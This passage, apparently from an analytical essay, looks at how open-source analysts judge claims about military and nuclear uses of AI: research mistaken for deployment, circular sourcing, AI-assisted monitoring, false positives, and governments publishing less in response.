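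The opposite error is to treat research as if the military were already using it. In 2010 DARPA invited proposals for a "smart camera" that could recognise what people were doing, detect anything unusual and predict what would happen next. In 2022 it was still asking for software to analyse activity in images and video, this time alongside a human analyst. Someone who read only the 2010 document might have assumed that the Army would soon have such a camera.

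A careless summary can present possible uses of AI as actual ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists eight ways to integrate AI into nuclear systems. Seven of the descriptions say what AI "may" or "can" do. Only the one on monitoring says that AI systems "are used", and it covers intelligence and surveillance as well as launch warning.

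The same 2026 report states that AI is already part of some components of NC3, but it doesn't identify the components or say how the participants knew. The report of an FAS workshop a year earlier described older, rule-based AI in the US warning system. FAS organised both events, and some participants in the second may have read the first report. The two statements should therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence until somebody shows that they came from different sources.

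Reporting on Pine Gap has a similar problem. Doyle's article appeared on two websites and draws on Cronau's 2024 report and an October 2026 newspaper story. Tanter verified the satellite analysis for Cronau and gave the newspaper its expert comment. A reader who found all four pages would still be relying largely on Tanter's judgement. He may well be right, but repeating his judgement across several pages doesn't add evidence for it.

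Repeated reporting is less of a problem when readers can check the original evidence. Dozens of articles about the silos also came from a few discoveries, but anyone could buy a satellite image of Yumen and look for the shelters. Readers have no comparable way to check a claim about software in a closed command centre.

When Cameron Stanley, who runs the renamed Pentagon office, announced the new name, he said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". That is reasonable evidence that the office wants people to see its AI as ready for use. Like Russia's claims about the Poseidon torpedo, it doesn't show how well the AI systems work, or even which ones are in use.

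### What AI tools add to open-source analysis

AI has made open-source analysis far more powerful, and some of the limits described here may soon be out of date. The CSET researchers used a language model to read and translate thousands of Chinese military requests, which few organisations could have done until recently. An AI agent could now check procurement sites every day, save each notice before anyone removed it, and look for the same supplier in patents and job advertisements.

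Panda says he has greatly increased his use of AI since late 2025 and now has about 40 AI research agents, coordinated from an old laptop. He has built programs to collect North Korean and Chinese state media, and he uses AI to simulate missile trajectories and check drafts for errors. He calls it a "force multiplier" that leaves more time for reading and thinking. His account is one enthusiast's experience and includes no measured comparison of results with and without AI. His impression from a recent meeting of leaders in the field was that most were not yet using AI deeply, so there may be large gains still to come.

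AI also helps detect nuclear activity that leaves physical traces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, combining data on ground tremors, sound and radioactive particles. An AI that searched every new satellite image of western China for shelters might have found Yumen months earlier. But the same paper warns that states seeking nuclear weapons can use widely available software to avoid some tests that outsiders would notice.

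How much AI helps open-source monitoring depends on whether the evidence is hard to analyse or hard to obtain. There are more procurement notices and satellite images than people can examine, so AI helps a great deal with those. But the documents that would show how much authority a secret warning model has, and how well it performs, aren't public. More capable AI can help analysts make better guesses from the same public material, but it doesn't give them access to classified test reports.

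AI could plausibly work out secrets by combining many harmless details. A job notice, a purchase of cooling equipment and a contractor's award may mean little separately but together show that a base is preparing to run large models. The US has rules on classifying compilations because details can be combined in this way. Combining them would mostly help to establish that a programme exists and perhaps what it is for. Even a very good compilation is unlikely to reveal whether an officer has time to question the model's output.

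More searching also produces more false leads. Suppose that 10 of 9,000 military notices really concern nuclear systems. An AI tool catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 90. An analyst now has to read 99 notices instead of 9,000, which is a huge saving. Someone who skipped the reading and reported 99 nuclear notices would have exaggerated the number tenfold. (These numbers are invented.)

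The false report about the Chinese ship shows that people sometimes skip the reading, even when armed forces are about to act on the result. Panda asks his models to state their confidence beside each claim, and when a model rates an entire answer as low confidence, he takes this as a sign that AI won't get far with the question. This is sensible, though a model can also be confident and wrong. *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), an article about how adversaries could attack the models that analyse satellite images, calls for a culture of scepticism towards AI. A country that wanted to mislead outside analysts might now try to fool their software too.

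Governments can also respond to better monitoring tools by publishing less, which would leave those tools with less material to analyse. An agency that once assumed nobody would connect a staff list with a contract notice now has to expect software to do it within minutes. There is no evidence that the Pentagon's AI office removed names from its website for this reason, but other offices might.
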